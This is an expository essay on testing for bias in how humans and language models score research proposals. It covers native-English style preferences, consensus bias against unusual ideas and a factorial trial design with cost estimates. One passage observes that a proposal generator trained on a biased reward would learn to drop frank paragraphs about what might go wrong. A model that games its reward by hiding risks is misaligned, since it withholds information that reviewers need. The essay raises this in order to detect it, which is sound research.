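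Macharla Vasu and colleagues also checked whether their test could detect a preference, a step that Alharbi's audit needed. In the main test, their six model reviewers barely distinguished between native-sounding and non-native-sounding English, giving the native version the higher score 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as the other. The researchers then told three of the models to put substantial weight on style. GPT-5.5 favoured the native version 6.8 times as often as the other, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4.3 times as often, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 2.2 times. The ratios near 1 in the main test therefore probably reflect a weak preference rather than an insensitive test.

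*LLM-REVal* (2025) found that model reviewers undervalued critical human-written work, partly because of how the work framed critical discussion. A team can also score each proposal with and without a frank paragraph on what might go wrong. If the paragraph lowers the reward, the generator will learn in training to leave it out.

Human raters should judge some of the same rewrites. If the polished version wins 55% of comparisons judged by people and 70% of those judged by the reward model, training has made the bias worse, and both the model and the data need fixing. The human ratings are the more expensive part, because detecting an effect as small as the 0.2 standard deviations that professional editing produced among economists takes about 390 ratings per arm.

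### Comparing unusual and mainstream proposals

Making an unusual proposal conventional changes its idea, so a test for consensus bias has to compare different proposals and use their results. The team first needs to measure how unusual each proposal is. Boudreau and colleagues used the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together before. Northwestern University's *AI is changing who wins research grants* describes a study that measured how much US federal grant proposals differed from recently funded work. Proposals with stronger signs of AI writing differed less, and the study traced this to their ideas as well as their wording. A pool of model-written proposals may therefore contain few unusual ones to test.

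The obvious comparison takes mainstream and unusual proposals that later had equal results and asks whether raters scored the unusual ones lower. The opposite comparison takes proposals with equal scores and asks which kind turned out better. Both can mislead when one kind really is better on average, and they err in opposite directions. Suppose unusual proposals are worse by 0.5 on average, and that merit within each kind, noise in the scores and noise in the results all have a standard deviation of 1:

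| Comparison | Fair raters | Raters who mark unusual proposals down by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal results: how much lower the unusual ones scored | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Equal scores: how much better the unusual ones turned out | −0.25 | +0.25 |

Even when raters are fair, noise makes the first comparison seem to show a bias against unusual proposals and the second a bias in their favour. A good result is partly luck, and an unusual proposal with a good result is more likely to have been lucky because fewer unusual proposals were good to begin with. The team should conclude that raters undervalued unusual proposals only if both comparisons suggest a bias against them.

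Scores could be corrected for novelty. In Times Higher Education's *Highly novel research proposals 'being systematically rejected'*, Professor Riedl suggests measuring each proposal's novelty and factoring it into funding decisions. Without evidence from research results, such a correction could reward unusual proposals that deserved their low scores.

A related test is whether proposals that a minority of reviewers loved did better than their average scores predicted. Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, tried this on 227 biomedical grants. Grants with better average scores tended to receive more citations, and the best-scoring grants received about double the average number. Neither the standard deviation nor the range of the reviewers' scores helped predict citations.

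That is weak evidence against protecting minority favourites, because the study contained hardly any. The funder had chosen the 227 from 2,063 applications by average score, so an application with one enthusiast and several doubters rarely got money. Among the funded grants, disagreement was strongly correlated with the worst score an application received (0.80) and hardly at all with the best (0.05), so it usually meant one unhappy reviewer. Barnett and colleagues describe a proposed scheme in which a funder would draw lots among applications that divided the reviewers but got some high scores. The winners' results would provide the missing evidence on whether the enthusiasts had been right.

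Conference papers partly avoid this problem because many rejected papers can still collect citations. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) followed submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025 and used citation patterns to measure how disruptive each became. Neither the average review score nor the variance predicted disruptiveness, with correlations no larger than 0.005. The 13,716 rejected papers were on average as disruptive as the 8,586 accepted ones. If reviewers had strongly marked down disruptive work, the rejected papers should have been more disruptive, but they were only slightly so, and only among the most disruptive tenth. The result gives little support to a strong consensus bias, but it also suggests that the scores don't reflect this kind of merit.

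Acceptance decisions would be a poor substitute for such results. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that among papers with high or borderline average scores, those that divided reviewers were less likely to be accepted. A team that measured success by acceptance would therefore favor papers that reviewers agreed on.

The reward model needs its own check, and a team can do a rough one without any results. When Baig and colleagues had five language models score novelty, the scores correlated with the researchers' preferences but not with the models' own (−0.22 to 0.12). So a language model can recognize novelty and still give it no weight when it chooses. A team can likewise correlate novelty scores with its raters' preferences and with those of its trained reward model. If the raters favored novelty and the model doesn't, training has failed to pass on that preference.

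### A trial that compares the choices

These tests measure biases one at a time. To find out which way of collecting judgments works best, a team could run a factorial trial, in which every option for one choice appears with every option for the others. Three choices with two options each make eight conditions:

- author names shown or hidden
- original writing or normalized writing
- raters from the proposal's own field or from other fields

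Each proposal goes to eight raters, one per condition, and nobody sees the same proposal twice. Every rating counts toward all three comparisons, so the trial needs far fewer ratings than three separate experiments. The names should be the real ones, since swapped names would reveal bias but couldn't show whether knowing an author's record improves the judgments. The team should judge each condition by how often its scores favour the proposal that later turned out better, rather than by agreement.

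TASTE's timings, which work out at 6 minutes per proposal alone and 4 more for discussion, give a rough price.

| What the trial should detect | Ratings | Hours alone | Extra hours for discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding names narrows the gap between famous and unknown authors by 0.3 | 1,400 | 140 | 93 |
| One option picks the better proposal 65% of the time and the other 60% | 12,480 | 1,248 | 832 |

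The first row needs four times as many ratings as the simple name swap because it measures a change in a gap. The second row assumes that the two options choose differently on a quarter of the pairs, so it needs about 780 pairs with known results, or 1,560 proposals with eight ratings each. Leaving out the discussion saves 40% of the time and keeps the ratings independent, but specialists would still have to supply half of the 1,248 hours.

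The results are much harder to get than the ratings. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* reported 103 hours per idea, and at that rate carrying out 1,560 proposals would take about 160,000 hours. Using published experiments would take less work, but each pair that Wen and colleagues collected comes from a single paper, so both methods have the same authors and showing the names can't favour either. Pairs from public leaderboards have different authors, but a specialist may already know which method won. The team would do best to use work in progress, rated before anyone has the results.

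Trials are scarce in this area. Barnett and colleagues cite a systematic review that found only eight studies of ways to make peer review of funding more effective or efficient. Alharbi's audit is structured like the proposed trial, in that it crossed author identity with three other factors on the same manuscripts, but its reviewers were models and it didn't track the papers' later results. A funder that already collects several reviews per application could add the three comparisons at little cost. It would also have to fund some proposals that its reviewers disliked, or the trial would have the same gap as the 227 grants.
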